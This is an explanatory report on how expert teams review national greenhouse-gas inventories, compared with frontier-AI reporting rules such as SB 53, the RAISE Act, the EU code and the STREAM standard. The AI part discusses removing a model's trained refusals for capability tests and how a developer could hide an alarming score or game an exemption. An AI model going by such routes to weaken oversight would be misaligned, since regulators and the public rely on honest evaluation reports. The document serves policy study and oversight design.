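Under the Paris Agreement, a country must have an in-country review of its first report and of at least two reports in any ten-year period, one of which must be the report that shows whether it met its target. It must also have an in-country review if the previous review team recommended one, and it may ask for one at any time. Developing countries that need flexibility can choose a centralised review instead. Desk reviews should take place at most once every five years, and should not be used for the first report after a country sets or updates its target.

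The least developed countries and small island states may go through a centralised review as a group. The first such review of least developed countries took place in Kigali, Rwanda, in May 2026. Sharing a team saves time and travel. This matters because countries had submitted 129 reports by February 2026, according to Jigme (2026) in *Transparency Outlook*, and the secretariat held 50 reviews during 2025.

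### What a team may not do

Reviewers need the government's consent for every country visit under both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. A Kyoto team that wanted an extra visit had to give its reasons and send a list of questions in advance, and the country could still refuse.

Reviewers also do not measure emissions. Under the Kyoto guidance on correcting estimates, teams were not supposed to generate new data about a country, or even spend much time searching for national data that the government had not given them. The Paris rules do not explicitly ban measuring, but they define an inventory review as a check of whether the submitted information is consistent with the reporting rules, and they require the review to be "non-intrusive". A team can ask for a laboratory's record of the lime in a clinker sample, but its job does not include taking another sample or installing a sensor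 in the kiln's chimney.

The Paris rules expressly forbid review teams from making political judgements or assessing whether a country's climate target, domestic policies or aid to other countries are adequate. Teams also may not question whether a developing country really needs the flexibility it has claimed. They do consider whether a country is making progress towards its target.

### Adjustments under Kyoto

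A Kyoto team that received no satisfactory answer could make an adjustment, replacing the country's estimate with a cautious one. It could do so only if the estimate was missing or did not follow the guidelines, and only after giving the country a chance to fix the problem. Poor documentation was enough to justify an adjustment if it prevented the team from judging the estimate.

Where possible, the team replaced only the faulty part of an estimate. In the cement example, it would keep the country's figure of 10 million tonnes of clinker and change the emission factor. If a whole estimate was missing, the team preferred to calculate one using a tier 1 method. If that was impossible, it could extend the trend from earlier years, or use a related statistic or an average from similar countries.

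The review team then multiplied its replacement estimate by a conservativeness factor, chosen to make the result unfavourable to the country. A country's emissions limit for the Kyoto period depended on its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The factor therefore lowered base-year estimates, which reduced the limit, and raised estimates for later years, which made the limit harder to meet.

| Uncertainty of the figure | Factor for later years | Factor for the base year | Example of an emission factor in this band |
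|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 | Carbon dioxide from power stations |
| Over 10% to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 | Carbon dioxide from cement |
| Over 30% to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 | Methane from livestock digestion |
| Over 50% to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 | Nitrous oxide from nitric acid production |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 | Methane from coal mines |

With the default factor of 0.52, the adjusted estimate for cement is

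10 million × 0.52 × 1.06 = 5.51 million tonnes.

The adjusted estimate is 1.11 million tonnes more than the country reported. If its inventory totalled 100 million tonnes, the adjustment would raise the total by 1.1 percent. If the kilns really emitted 5.04 million tonnes but the government could not produce the laboratory records, the country would lose 0.47 million tonnes of its emissions limit because of poor paperwork. If heavy use of slag meant that the reported 4.4 million tonnes was correct, it would lose the full 1.11 million.

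Review teams applied the same approach in reverse to the base year. If the country made 8 million tonnes of clinker in 1990 and claimed an emission factor of 0.60 without evidence, it would report 4.8 million tonnes of CO2. The team would cut this to 8 million × 0.52 × 0.94 = 3.91 million tonnes.

An adjustment could not work in the country's favour. If the country had used 0.44 for both years, its 1990 figure would be 3.52 million tonnes. The team would leave that low figure alone but raise the later one to 5.51 million. Cement emissions would then appear to have grown by 57 percent, although clinker production grew by only 25 percent. A sensible government would submit a properly documented estimate for both years before the base-year figure became final.

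The governments that adopted these rules said that adjustments were meant to give countries an incentive to submit complete and accurate inventories. Adjustments do this well for honest errors and omissions. A country gains nothing by leaving out an awkward source if reviewers notice the gap and fill it with a high estimate. The incentive is also strongest for sources where the science is least certain, since a country that could not document methane from its coal mines faced a 37 percent increase in the replacement factor.

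The incentive could fail for a country whose true emissions were unusually high. The conservativeness factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the assumed range of error, so even if the assumptions are right, the true value for a later year has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the adjusted one. The very dusty kilns in the earlier example would emit 5.64 million tonnes, so a government that hid the dust records and accepted an adjustment to 5.51 million would have 0.13 million tonnes less counted against it. A team that thought the result too low could depart from the standard factor, but it had to justify this in its report, and without the hidden records it would have little evidence. Adjustments also did not correct a false figure that looked normal, such as an invented factor of 0.50 with convincing documents.

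If a country rejected an adjustment, the treaty's Compliance Committee decided the matter. A country that didn't reply was treated as having accepted. If reviewers agreed, a country could later replace an adjusted estimate with a better one, up to the submission of its 2012 inventory. An adjustment to the base year was permanent once the country's emissions limit had been fixed.

### What changed under Paris

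Reviewers under the Paris Agreement can't adjust a country's estimates. The agreement requires reviews to be "facilitative" and "non-punitive" and to respect national sovereignty. If the country never explains its factor of 0.44, the team writes a recommendation, and 4.4 million tonnes remains in the national total. The next team must prioritize problems that earlier teams raised, and the agreement's compliance committee may consider some persistent ones.

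The team makes a *recommendation* when a country has not met a mandatory requirement, which the rules express with the word "shall". For weaker requirements it offers an *encouragement*. The distinction can turn on a few sentences in the written document, as UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025) shows. Suppose a country uses tier 1 for cement even though cement is a key category:

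- If its document clearly explains that it lacked the resources for a better method, the team only encourages it to use one.
- If it gives this explanation only when the team asks, the team recommends adding it to the document and encourages a better method.
- If it gives no explanation at all, the team recommends that it either use a suitable method or document its reasons.

Flexibility for developing countries can change what the team expects. Some allowances reduce the information required. A country may, for example, end its inventory three years before the submission date instead of two. The team accepts a three-year gap but makes a recommendation if the gap is four years. Other allowances make a duty optional, so a missing plan for internal checks leads to an encouragement. In either case, the country must name the allowance, explain what it lacks and estimate when it will improve.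 The team checks for these statements but cannot dispute the country's need for the allowance.

The softer approach is understandable because many governments are reporting for almost the first time, and a heavy penalty for poor documentation would fall mainly on those with the fewest staff. There was also a clearer reason to adjust a country's number under Kyoto, where it counted against a binding limit, than under Paris, where countries set their own targets. But a country that could produce good records and prefers not to now has much less to lose than it did under Kyoto.

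### Keeping different teams consistent

Two teams might treat the same fault differently. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments asked lead reviewers to recommend a common approach to adjustments and, if necessary, limits on teams' freedom to depart from the standard factors, according to a draft decision the UNFCCC published in 2005. Under the Paris Agreement, lead reviewers meet every year to agree on guidance for difficult cases. Between meetings, the secretariat collects questions from teams and countries and keeps a database of issues from past reviews.

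In May 2026, 87 lead reviewers and other experts met in Bonn and settled eight issues, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). Few concerned the inventory directly. One that did was what to do when a country does not submit the common reporting tables for its inventory; the team should recommend that it do so. Several dealt with progress towards targets, where teams' practices had differed, according to UN Climate Change's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026). For example, if a target depends on foreign aid, the country itself states whether it received the aid, and the team does not judge this.

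The lead reviewers also agreed on guidance for identifying what help developing countries need. A UNFCCC draft distinguishes a fault in the report from the lack of capacity that may have caused it. In the cement example, the fault would be the missing lime measurements, and the missing capacity might be trained staff or a laboratory. The draft also includes a request that governments encourage experts to take exams in more than one review subject, which would make it easier to put teams together.

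### The simplified review

In years when no full Paris report is due, the secretariat carries out a simplified review of developed countries' inventories without an expert team. It sends the country a draft within six weeks of submission, the country has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat publishes the result within another four. The expert team for the next full review follows up on the findings.

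The first round covered 41 countries in 2025. The secretariat built a spreadsheet tool in three months, with no extra money, and ran seven checks on the common reporting tables. The checks produced 7,712 findings, or about 188 per country. The table gives the count for each check, from Torres (2025), *Report back on requests from the first BTR LRs meeting*. It also gives the changes that lead reviewers requested in May 2026 for the next round in 2027.

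| Check | What the tool flags | Findings in 2025 | Change for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation keys | A different key from last time | 3,250 | Identify changes better |
| Consistency over time | An unusual jump between years | 1,628 | Check only the latest five years |
| Completeness | "Not estimated", or a missing gas or sector | 1,210 | Use another reporting table to find "not estimated" entries |
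| Recalculations | A revision of more than 2 percent to a significant source | 724 | None |
| Implied emission factors | A value outside the range for developed countries | 402 | Publish the range |
| Key categories | A category that is newly key | 385 | Identify them better |
| Fuel totals | A gap of more than 5 percent between two ways of calculating fuel use or its emissions | 113 | None |

The last check adds up the fuel used in each part of the economy and compares the total with a separate calculation based on the national fuel supply. The country provides both sets of data, but a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in exactly the same form in the other.

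A finding is a reason to look more closely and may not indicate a fault. UNFCCC's *Report on the simplified review of the national inventory report of Ukraine* (2025) lists 56 unusual changes between years. One is a 59 percent fall in cement emissions from 2008 to 2009, during the global financial crisis. Another is a 71 percent fall in carbon dioxide from iron and steel production from 2021 to 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. The tool correctly flagged both, but both have obvious explanations unrelated to bad accounting.

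The Ukrainian case also shows why lead reviewers wanted two of the changes to the review. Of the 56 changes flagged in Ukraine's inventory, 33 date from the 1990s and would probably be flagged in every review, while only 15 fall within the latest five years. The review also marked Ukraine's emission factor for nitric acid as "above range" without giving the range, so a reader could not tell whether it was slightly or far above it. Several countries raised this problem in the secretariat's survey, although 31 of the 33 that replied were satisfied with the process overall.

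The simplified review would probably flag the factor of 0.44 in the cement example, but it would not establish whether slag explained it, because the tool reads only the tables and the explanation belongs in the written document. The secretariat had also planned to check whether countries were using sufficiently advanced methods, but dropped the idea because the tables were not detailed enough. In 2025 it tried using AI to assess the written documents, but the system answered some specific questions wrongly, and people would have had to check its work. In May 2026 the lead reviewers asked the secretariat to test a few AI tools for this task, if it could find the money.

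## What AI developers must report and what their reports contain

AI developers have no common set of tables like the one every country fills in when it files a climate inventory. Several governments now require developers to report on the risks of their most advanced models, but each developer still mostly decides which tests to run and how to describe the results.

### The rules in December 2026

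California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They can include these summaries in their ordinary model reports.

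New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The frameworks and reports it requires are nearly identical to California's. A law firm's comparison, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes them as identical, but the amended text (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. The California law does not include the words "in detail".

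New York also has a new office to run the scheme. The office opened registration for large developers in November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). A research centre at Binghamton University will help it review developers' frameworks, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The centre may become the closest American equivalent of an expert review team. It is also supposed to evaluate advanced AI systems itself, whereas inventory reviewers do not measure emissions.

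In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. A proposal to delay other parts of the EU's AI law does not directly affect that power, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Most of the relevant developers have signed the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which sets out one way to comply and includes a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Developers may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

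The G7 countries' Hiroshima reporting framework is voluntary too. Organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, publishes the answers.

| | Evaluations | Outside assessors | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish summaries of risk assessments and results at release | State the extent of their involvement | Send summaries of any risk assessments to a state office, normally every three months |
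| RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, but the state office must agree to any other schedule |
| EU code | Send a full report to the Commission's AI Office before release | Must use them, with two exemptions | Decide whether the risks are acceptable before continuing to develop or use the model |
| G7 framework | Describe how the organisation evaluates risks | Describe any use of them | No specific duty |

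California's rules and the EU code differ greatly on outside assessors, though the table does not show this. A developer in California could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. Signatories of the EU code must bring in qualified independent assessors unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find any after reasonable efforts. They must also give the assessors adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's internal calculations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

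The EU report also comes closer to providing evidence that someone could check. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. But the public sees at most a summary of it.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly outside audit of compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). An earlier version of New York's law also required audits, but the final one does not (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The American rules could still change, because a draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes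 three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### Models that never leave the company

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, lets its own engineers use it, and releases it in July. In California, the developer would send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from this internal use, probably by April. The public would see nothing about the model until July, because these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. If the developer never released the model, the public would have only the framework's general account of how the company handles internal risks.

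Developers also have some flexibility in timing. Under AGORA's text, a developer may replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" of its own. The developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the tests.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office may therefore know that an unreleased model exists, but the full model report is due only before the model goes on the market.

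In both states, giving a powerful model to even a few business partners or selected customers for their own use counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a report. Giving it to an outside assessor mainly for testing does not count as deployment and does not trigger a report.

No public list shows which unreleased models an AI developer is using. In a climate inventory, by contrast, a cement company's output may be confidential, but the withheld figure is marked with the code C and the company's emissions are still included in the national total.

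### The STREAM standard

None of these laws specifies what a good account of a single test should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for which they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other.

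| Part | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability and threat the test concerns; the results that would show the ability is present or absent; a sample question and response |
| Test design | The number of questions; their type and scoring method; how the authors made and checked the grading criteria |
| Grading by people | Who the graders were; how they worked; how often they agreed |
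| Grading by a model | Which model, with any changes; how it graded; whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test and any changes made to get round them; the prompts, tools and other techniques |
| Model's performance | Statistics such as the mean or maximum; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
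| Human comparison | Who took part and how the testers recruited them; their scores and any differences from the model's test; how the testers got them to perform well |
| No human comparison | Why it was unsuitable or impractical; another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its link to the results; what would prove it wrong, and whether the developer recorded this beforehand; a forecast of near-future performance; the time allowed for studying results before release; any notable disagreements |

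The criterion about time matters because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, testing teams work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. The elicitation criteria help readers judge whether a model scored low because it lacks the ability or only because of weak elicitation and trained refusals.

Two invented entries for the same virology test show the difference the standard is meant to make:

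- *Inadequate:* "On a set of virology questions, the model scored below expert level."
- *Adequate:* "We removed the release version's trained refusals and gave it 300 multiple-choice questions, with web search and one attempt at each. It got 20 percent right, with a margin of error of 5 points. We paid 36 virologists with doctorates to answer the same questions with web search and up to 30 minutes for each. They averaged 22 percent. We had decided beforehand that only a score below 10 percent would rule out expert-level help."

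A complete entry would also include a sample question and the answer key's author. Even without these details, the entry undermines the first version's claim, because the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 25 percent and so may match the experts' score. By the developer's own rule, the test has not ruled out expert-level help.

If details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the model report. This resembles the inventory rule that lets reviewers see confidential business data.

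McCaslin and colleagues also turned the criteria into a rubric for grading model reports. They stress that it measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer whose model scored 58 percent could write the adequate entry with a false score of 20 percent and lose no marks. The rubric could still expose the weakness that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's verdict on CB-2, because one criterion is whether the report states what result would have changed the conclusion.

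### How well developers score on paper

Several groups have graded what developers publish.

**SaferAI's ratings.** Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They applied 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

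They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion. If one company scored 50 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 0 and 50, each would average 25, but the ceiling would be 50. So companies could triple the median score by adopting each other's best practices. This makes it harder to dismiss the low scores as a product of standards borrowed from older industries, although a ceiling of 54 percent suggests that those standards are part of the explanation.

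The gap was largest for governance, where the ceiling was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they judged whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good it was, and that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. A company could therefore score well while ignoring its own framework, or score badly despite careful work it never wrote down.

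The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
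|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the institute's survey also got the five highest scores. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the institute more evidence about a company and is itself one of the 37 indicators. The index therefore partly measures how much a company tells the institute, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is much too small to show a difference in safety.

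Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An inventory is easier to check than the index in this respect. The index does raise useful questions about conduct. For example, it recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use "rather than after".

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The drop is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. An inventory compiler who changed methods in this way would have to recalculate the earlier year before claiming a trend.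 The index also measures only disclosure, so a company can score high even if the results it discloses are alarming or false.

The ratings also use different scales. Anthropic's framework scored 34 percent with SaferAI and B- with the institute's panel, although both assessed how it identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Anthropic revised the framework between the two ratings, but the difference is probably due more to how strict the graders were.

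### Inventory rules beside AI rules

| Inventory rule | Nearest AI equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common tables | Lists of topics in the state laws; STREAM's reporting template | A list of tests that every developer must report on |
| Default methods | "State-of-the-art" elicitation in the EU code | A fixed default that readers can recognise |
| Reasons for gaps | Duty to describe redactions; EU exemptions from outside assessment | Duty to name tests that the developer did not run |
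| Recalculation | Duty to publish and justify major changes to a framework within 30 days | Duty to retest older models |
| Stated uncertainty | A STREAM criterion | A duty in either state law |

#### Default methods

Climate inventory reviewers immediately recognise the default emission factor for clinker, but the name of an AI benchmark is less informative because the developer may have modified the test. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI reported a score on ProtocolQA, an existing test about laboratory procedures, after replacing its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers couldn't compare the result with scores on the original.

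The EU code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This standard usefully changes with the field, whereas some default emission factors have stayed the same for twenty years. But a reviewer has to argue about whether a developer met the standard rather than look the answer up.

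#### A code for "not evaluated"

Notation keys would be fairly easy to copy. An agreed list of tests could use codes much like those in an inventory. An invented developer might fill in part of it as follows:

| Test | Result | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 0.58 | | |
| Breaking into a simulated company network | | Not evaluated | The test takes six weeks, and the previous model failed every task |
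| Planning the release of a pathogen | | Confidential | An outside assessor holds the score |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | | Included elsewhere | The report on an earlier version gives the score |
| Reading laboratory photographs | | Not applicable | The model cannot process images |

With a list like this one, the developer that left out the one alarming result from its six cyberattack tests would have to publish the score, mark it confidential and let an assessor see it, or falsely write "not evaluated". Both state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the code, the developer could still conceal the result, but it would have to make a false statement instead of silently omitting the score, and an employee or a retest could expose that statement.

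A reviewer can also question the reasons. For example, the previous model's failures are a weak excuse for skipping a test if the new model is much more capable. The main difficulty is keeping the list current. Developers would need new tests as models mastered the old ones, and a list revised as slowly as the inventory guidelines would soon be useless. The list would also miss any test that a developer invented and never mentioned.

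#### Retesting older models

Anthropic's retests on the virology test are an example of what recalculation would involve. When Anthropic updated its software for the test, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The newer Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, which is 0.02 above its predecessor's old score but 0.01 below the retest score. Anthropic published the retests voluntarily. A rule based on inventory practice would require developers to publish such retests whenever they changed a test, with the old and new scores side by side and an explanation.

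These differences are tiny, but they could matter under the EU code, which lets a developer skip outside assessment if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed. A change of method that made the new model look weaker could help the developer qualify for this exemption.

Sometimes a developer can't run a retest because it has retired the old model. Converting the old score, as inventory compilers do, would work badly for the virology test. With the new software, Claude Opus 5 got 0.93 times its old score and Mythos 5 got 1.05 times its old score. A retired model with an old score of 0.50 might get 0.47 or 0.53, and the data don't show which estimate is better. It seems safer to mark such a score as not comparable.

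Companies also change their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat from a commitment. The state laws address this by requiring developers to justify major changes, but the requirement applies to the framework and not to the test results.

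#### Stated uncertainty

A test's margin of error usually covers only chance, such as which questions happened to be in the test. It does not cover poor elicitation, which can matter far more. Some published scores on dangerous biology tasks use "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 20 percent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is

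1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent.

Both figures could be correct to within a few points. A reader who knew the margins but not the number of attempts would still badly misjudge the model.

### Dangerous capability has no tonne

The AI rules described so far are mostly less complete versions of the inventory rules, and governments could fill in much of what is missing. But better drafting would not give safety scores a common unit like the one used for greenhouse gases. A country that emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane can count each tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide and report a total of 33 million tonnes. Adding a model's scores of 0.58 on virology and 0.40 on cyberattacks gives 0.98, which is not a meaningful total.

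Several inventory rules depend on a country's total emissions. A country can leave out sources that are very small relative to that total, but a developer has no total risk to compare with when calling a risk negligible. Key categories do not carry over either, because nobody can list the risks that make up 95 percent of a model's danger. Safety evaluations also have no formula like activity data × emission factor that would let a reviewer recalculate the conclusion from its parts.

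The tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent is partly a convention, as the changes to methane's conversion factor show. AI regulators could perhaps agree on a similar convention. A possible starting point is SB 53's definition of a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The natural unit would be the expected number of such incidents.

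With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this. Ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 1 percent chance of success without the model and a 3 percent chance with it. The model then adds

10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2 expected successes a year.

The number of groups corresponds to activity data, and the increase in their chance of success to an emission factor. But a country has records of its clinker production, while nobody has reliable statistics on secret weapons projects. The answer would be 0.04 with 2 groups and 1 with 50. The increase in the chance of success is just as uncertain. Methane's warming effect follows from physics and is the same whoever emits it, but no accepted method converts a score on virology questions into a probability of making a weapon. SaferAI's low scores for defining acceptable risk suggest that companies do not currently commit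 to numbers of this kind.

One reply is that reporting rules can standardize the procedure without a common unit. An inventory compiler doesn't need tonnes to enter "not estimated", document a method or explain a revision. This seems right for a single test. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one reports a score of 20 percent from single attempts while the other reports 67 percent from five. If both follow STREAM, readers can see why the scores differ. If a rule also required every developer to report both figures, readers could compare the models directly. The procedure would then serve much the same purpose as a common unit, at least until developers began training their models for that test.

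The reply works less well across different tests. If one model is better at virology and the other at cyberattacks, even perfect reporting will not show which is more dangerous or where a regulator with few staff should look first. The AI Safety Index's experts deal with this problem by choosing their own weights, which is reasonable for a public grade but would be a weak basis for a legal limit.

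A procedure also can't establish that a threshold is sensible. If a rule required developers to state in advance what score would change their conclusion, a reviewer could check whether they applied that threshold. A developer that set the threshold at 0.90 and scored 0.58 would pass that check, even if the real danger began at 0.40.

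## Studies of what inventory review changed and what it cost

Few people have tried to measure how much expert review improved climate inventories or how much work it took. The most detailed attempt is *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* (Pulles, 2016), written by a former lead reviewer. Pulles estimated that reviewing about 40 developed countries took 4,000 working days a year, and found that the reviews hardly changed the countries' emissions totals.

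### Where the working days went

In early 2016 Pulles asked about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff how long their tasks took, and 46 replied. Nearly all had reviewed a subject such as energy or waste, about half had led a team, and six had supported teams as secretariat staff. The workload figures are therefore rough estimates made from memory by fewer than a quarter of the people asked.

For a centralised review, an expert typically spent two days per country preparing. For an in-country review it was six or seven. Everyone then worked full time through a six-day review week, and afterwards came the country's replies and the final report. Adding up the whole team and the secretariat staff gives about 83 working days per country for a centralised review and 150 for an in-country one. About a fifth of reviews were in-country, so 40 countries would need

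8 × 150 + 32 × 83 = 3,856 days,

which is close to Pulles's 4,000. Secretariat staff did about a quarter of the work. The total leaves out the time that each country's own compilers spent answering questions.

### Five estimates of the same year

Each new inventory replaces the old figures for past years, so changes are normally hard to trace. Pulles had yearly copies of the reviewers' database and could compare the five estimates of each country's 2008 emissions submitted from 2010 to 2014.

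Excluding land use, most revisions to a sector's figure were between 0.03 and 3 percent, and increases were about as common as decreases. The uncertainty of a national total is generally 3 to 8 percent. Suppose a country's five successive estimates of its 2008 emissions were 100.0, 100.8, 99.9, 100.5 and 100.3 million tonnes. Their standard deviation is about 0.4 million tonnes. If the total is uncertain by 5 million tonnes, nobody can tell from these estimates whether the last is closer to the truth than the first.

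For land use, by contrast, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported the same year as a source of emissions in some submissions and as a sink in others. Review teams had repeatedly accepted these swings. Pulles thought the IPCC's guidance was probably more to blame than the reviewers, and suggested dropping land use from the reports altogether if the science was really that uncertain.

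Pulles compared the review process to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut, and proposed that reviewers ignore any problem that would change the total by less than a half or a third of its uncertainty, if the country's inventory system was working properly. For a total of 100 million tonnes with an uncertainty of 5 million, the cut-off would be between 1.7 and 2.5 million. A team that judged by the national total would then ignore the suspicious cement factor of 0.44, which lowers the country's reported emissions by only 0.8 million tonnes.

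### Does a small change mean a useless review?

Pulles's data show that later reviews did not move totals much. They are weaker evidence that review made no difference.

A correction can be smaller than the uncertainty and still be an improvement. In the cement example, laboratory records lower the estimate from 5.2 to 5.04 million tonnes. The new figure is within the original uncertainty of 0.26 million tonnes either way, but it is based on better evidence. Pulles is right that the totals alone cannot prove this improvement, but it can be proved from the laboratory records.

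The even split between increases and decreases is also hard to interpret. Successful review would produce roughly this pattern if the errors were honest, because correcting them would raise some estimates and lower others. If reviewers had caught many governments understating their emissions, most revisions would have been upwards. The split is therefore evidence that reviewers did not catch widespread understatement, but it is not evidence against understatement that nobody noticed.

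Review may have produced its largest gains before the period Pulles studied. Pulles chose not to use inventories from before 2007 because the review process was still developing, and by 2007 most countries had well-established inventory systems. *Climate Change* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two revisions that Pulles's main comparison would miss. The first came too early. The team that reviewed Greece's 2006 inventory rejected several of its estimates, and the resulting adjustments cut baseline energy emissions from 82 to 78 million tonnes, or about 5 percent. The second concerns land use. A team reviewing Australia's inventory pointed out that the way farmers manage cropland affects emissions, and the revised figure for cropland in 1990 was 138 percent lower, which turned a source into a sink.

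Another difficulty is that countries recalculate for many reasons, such as better fuel data from a statistics office or a new emission factor measured by a laboratory. Pulles assumed that most revisions were responses to review by the country itself or by the UN teams. If this is wrong, the reviewers deserve less credit for the changes. The revisions were small in total, so the part due to review was probably small too, unless it offset changes with other causes.

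Data on revisions cannot show whether review deters misreporting. If a country's power stations burned 12 million tonnes of coal, its ministry might be tempted to report 10 million but give the true figure because it expects reviewers to compare it with trade statistics. That figure would then need no revision. Pulles acknowledged that review might deter cheating and increase confidence, but did not try to measure either effect.

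A test of deterrence would need similar countries that faced no review. GAO came closest by comparing seven large developed emitters with seven large developing ones, whose inventories nobody reviewed at the time. The latest inventories from five of the seven developing countries stopped at 1994, and only Brazil and Mexico had calculated the uncertainty in theirs. But developing countries also had looser rules, less money and no emissions limits, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of review. Eleven of GAO's experts blamed weak incentives for the poor inventories, and only one mentioned the lack of feedback from reviewers.

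A new review scheme for AI could collect better evidence from the start. It could keep each model report's pre-review draft and record who prompted each change. It could also choose by lottery which reports get a full review and tell the developers of those reports before they submit their drafts. If their drafts were more careful than the others, that would suggest deterrence. With perhaps 20 reports a year, though, detecting anything but a large effect would take several years.

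### What reviewers and other experts say

Three years later Pulles and three co-authors published a paper that sounds much more positive. In *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), they wrote that they had seen "material improvements" in countries' reports as a direct result of UN reviews. They explained that countries act on the recommendations and that reviewers apply what they learn abroad to their own country's inventory.

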